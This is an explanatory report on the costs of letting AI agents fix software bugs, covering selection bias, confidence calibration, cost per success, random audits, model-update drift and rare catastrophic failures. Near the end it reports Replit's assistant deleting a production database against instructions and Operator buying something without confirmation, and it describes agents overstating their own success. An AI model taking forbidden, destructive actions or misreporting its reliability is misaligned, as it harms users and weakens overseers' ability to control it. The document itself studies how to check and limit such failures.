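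Picking reliable tasks from repeated runs produces the same error. If agent B attempts each of 100 tickets five times, it will succeed all five times on about 17 of them. Its success rate on those 17 is 100% in the data but will be 70% on the next attempt. Agent A would also have perfect records on some tickets, but it would keep succeeding on them. The company can't tell which agent it has from the results it used to pick the reliable tasks, at least if it looks only at the tasks it picked.

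The remedy is to use one set of results to choose the kinds of task, then measure the success rate on new tasks of those kinds. Twenty new tickets are enough to reveal a pick that looked good only by luck, because agent B would fix all 20 less than once in a thousand attempts, while an agent with a true rate of 99% would do so 82% of the time. If the company tests many picks, it should be just as suspicious of the best pick's new results, since they may also be due to luck.

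Proving that the agent's success rate on a kind of bug is above the 98.1% break-even point takes much more testing. By the zero-failure rule, the company would need 161 new tickets without a failure, and an agent with a true rate of 99% would manage that only a fifth of the time. But a wrong decision about checking costs little when the true rate is near the break-even point. At a true rate of 97%, skipping the check costs $18 per bug and keeping it costs $11.80. The costly mistake is to trust the agent with a kind of bug that it often fails to fix, and a small confirmation test usually prevents that. Until the company has proof that a rate is above break-even, it loses only $4.60 per bug by checking fixes that turn out to be 99% reliable.

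### Routing by the agent's own confidence

When no visible feature separates easy tasks from hard ones, the company can ask the agent how confident it is and send the low-confidence results to an engineer. The cut-off depends on costs. In one condition of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a wrong action costs four times as much as passing the case to a person. The system should then act alone only if its chance of being right is above 75%, because at 75% the expected cost of a wrong action equals the cost of passing the case on. For the software company, which can check a fix for $10, the cut-off is the 98.1% given earlier.

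A cut-off like this is useful only if the agent's confidence separates its failures from its successes. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of bugs and the company checks the fifth of its fixes with the lowest confidence. The average cost per bug depends on how many of the failures are in that fifth:

| Share of all failures in the checked fifth | Average cost per bug |
|---|---|
| 20% (no better than chance) | $51.20 |
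| 50% | $35.00 |
| 92% | $12.30 |
| 100% | $8.00 |

Checking everything costs $16, so routing by confidence saves money only if the checked fifth contains at least 85% of the failures, which is hard to achieve. Most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested on τ-bench did no better than the first row.

Poor calibration is easier to repair. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence and found overconfidence with all three. It concludes that such scores can rank cases but must be recalibrated before they are used as probabilities. The company can recalibrate them with graded tickets. If the agent fixed 80 of the 100 bugs on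 which it reported 95% confidence, the company should treat a future 95% as 80%.

This correction changes the scores but not their order, so it can't improve discrimination. To rank the fixes better, the company needs other information. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, fits a simple statistical model to features of the whole run instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. This improved both calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks.

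An agent's estimate of its own success also depends on when and how it is asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates before, during and after the work. The estimates made beforehand tended to be better at separating successes from failures than those made in a review afterwards, even though the agent had less information, but the differences weren't always significant. If the finding holds, a company could use these early estimates to decide which tasks to give the agent. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

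A company can let the model decide when to hand a case to a person, instead of asking it for a number. *Act or Escalate?* inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed cases over. The estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, although actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. A larger model from the same family could be better or worse calibrated than a smaller one. A model's estimate of its own accuracy also didn't predict its cut-off for handing over a case, so a company would have to measure both before relying on the model to ask for help.

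### Autonomy and required reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does on its own, the more reliable it has to be. They think this explains why programmers adopted AI coding assistants so widely even though the assistants make mistakes, since a person usually reviews the code before it takes effect.

If the company can reliably check the agent's work, the agent is worth using at any success rate above 17%. Without a reliable check, it must succeed at least 98.1% of the time to be the cheapest option, and that threshold rises with the cost of a failure. If a bad fix costs $6,000 instead of $600, the threshold is 99.8%, and at $60,000 it is 99.98%.

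An agent that works alone needs to be very reliable only if its failures can do a lot of damage. If a failure costs only $50, unchecked delegation costs an average of $5 per bug at p = 0.9, so a $10 check can't be worthwhile. A company can therefore make an agent safe to leave alone by reducing the loss from a failure instead of raising the success rate.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do. One agent diagnoses failures in running software and writes reports, but can't change anything. Another moves programs to a new software version in an isolated copy of the system, and its changes go live only after automated checks. In one case, the agent can reach production tools only through a restricted interface. More than half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, who can notice mistakes before they affect customers.

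Companies also limit how many steps an agent can take before a person checks its work. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. If each step goes right 98% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, an agent succeeds at a ten-step task 82% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time. This calculation ignores the fact that real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

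The survey describes agents from April to November 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and from events for agent developers. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how builders approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They suspect that human review will continue even after the weaknesses that made it necessary are gone.

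### Cost per success

When failures do no harm and success is easy to recognise, a company can let the agent try again, so the relevant measure is the cost of a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines *expected cost per success* as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If a run costs r and succeeds with probability p, this is r/p, because a success takes 1/p runs on average.

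Irregular tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, where a low success rate may make a model seem safer than it is. In one of its challenges, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a harder challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught could afford either amount, and Irregular considers such challenges practically solved.

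The estimated cost per success can be very imprecise. If the 1.7% came from two successes in 118 runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate would be 0.5% to 6%, and the cost per success could range from about $64 to $820. With no successes, the cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence than failing after $2.

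Irregular lists other limits. Prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Attackers may have better or worse tools than the evaluator, and a real target may have defences that the test lacks. Above all, the measure is misleading when a failed attempt has consequences, such as alerting the victim.

The last limit applies to most delegated work, because a failure such as a wrong refund causes a loss beyond the wasted attempt. Even when failures are harmless, someone has to check which runs succeeded, so the formula should include the cost of checking. Suppose each run costs $4, each check costs $10, and the agent fixes a given bug 54% of the time. Rerunning the agent until it succeeds then costs $14/0.54, or about $26 on average. Trying once, checking, and having an engineer redo the failures would cost $41.60.

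This calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same 54% chance. If the agent always fixes 54% of these bugs and always fails on the others, retries add cost without fixing any more bugs. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate that unlimited retries would raise GPT-5's cost advantage on GDPval from 1.18 to 1.63. They use its average success rate for every task, so the true figure would be lower if GPT-5 fails some tasks repeatedly. But they also point out that a professional reviews the second attempt faster than the first. A sensible company would give the task to a person after two or three failed attempts.

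### Auditing an agent in production

Once the agent is working on live tickets, reviewing only the results that look doubtful will catch failures, but it can't measure the overall success rate, because those results are more likely to be bad. The company also needs to check a random sample of the others. For two of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study, one handling insurance claims and one helping cloud engineers, a language model scores each response, experts review the low-scoring ones, and the team samples some of the high-scoring ones at random.

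To combine the two kinds of review, the company must weight them. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tickets in a week. The company reviews all 200 flagged fixes and finds 92 failures, then audits 50 of the other 800 at random and finds one. Each audited fix represents 16 fixes, so the estimated number of failures is 92 + 16 × 1 = 108, or 10.8%. Pooling all 250 reviews without weights would give 93/250, or 37%, and counting only the failures found would give 93/1,000, or 9.3%.

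The audit's error bar is wide because it checks only 50 of the 800 fixes that nobody flagged each week, so each failure it finds represents 16. One failure in 50 has a Wilson interval of 0.35% to 10.5%, or 3 to 84 failures among the 800. If ten weeks of audits find 10 failures in 500 fixes, the interval narrows to between 9 and 29 failures a week. Each weekly audit costs $500, compared with $8,000 for checking all 800 fixes.

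Complaints can't replace an audit. One participant in the 2025 workshops covered by *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST publication by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), warned that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some failures, such as a refund that is too large, don't make anyone unhappy at first. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they tested on τ-bench.

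Checking is often slow and expensive. According to Pan and colleagues, an insurance agent's mistakes may become apparent only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Rao and colleagues report more generally that correct answers for live cases can be late, costly or missing. They don't prescribe audit rates or alarm levels, and they describe best practice for monitoring as still at an early stage.

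### When the model or the work changes

The success rate of a deployed agent can change without the company doing anything, for example when a supplier updates the model. Even a better model may not improve the agent, because the company wrote its prompts and tools to suit the old model's behavior. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break existing workflows, and one team kept old models running alongside the updated ones for this reason.

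Before switching to a new version, the company should run it and the old version on the same recent tickets and compare the results ticket by ticket. It should also re-estimate the success rate for each kind of bug, because the average can improve while one unchecked kind gets worse. For example, the plan to leave bugs with steps to reproduce unchecked is based on a 99% success rate. If an update lowers that rate to 95%, leaving them unchecked costs $30 each instead of $6, and the company should go back to checking them, which costs $13 each.

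Participants in NIST's workshops wanted companies to record a baseline and set thresholds at which a change would trigger a review. Small audits are slow to reveal such a change. Suppose 2% of unflagged fixes normally fail, and the company audits 50 a week and investigates whenever it finds four or more failures. Chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the audit will reach the threshold in only 24% of weeks, so the company will take about a month on average to notice. With 200 audits a week and a threshold of nine failures, false alarms are about as rare, but the company will detect the change in about two weeks out of three. It could therefore audit heavily for a few weeks after an update and then cut back.

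The mix of work can change too, and the company can see this without grading anything. It can correct the estimate by reweighting the kinds of bug to match the new mix, as long as the agent's success rate on each kind hasn't changed. The company can only check that by grading new tickets.

### Rare, expensive failures

The calculation for the single-file bugs uses an average loss of $600 per failure, but most failures may cost far less. Suppose 99 bad fixes in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $50,000 because it wipes a customer's data. The average is $599, but an engineer who looks at 20 failures has an 82% chance of seeing only the $100 kind. If the company then uses $100 as the average loss, unchecked delegation seems to cost $10 per bug and checked delegation $16, so it drops the check. Its true cost per bug rises from $16 to about $60.

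Rabanser and colleagues cite two real failures like this. The coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated savings leave out catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval were catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables. If nobody checked the work, catastrophic mistakes costing about $20,000 each on average would cancel the $361 saving per task.

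Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. In their tests, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But the tests are far too small to rule out disasters that happen once in several thousand tasks.

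Random audits won't find such failures quickly either. At 50 audits a week, the company would have to go more than a year without finding a severe failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged fixes has one. It is usually cheaper to decide in advance which actions could cause a severe loss, such as deleting data or making a large payment, and have ordinary software block them until a person approves. The company can then base L on the failures that remain possible and use the success rate to decide how many of the other results to check.
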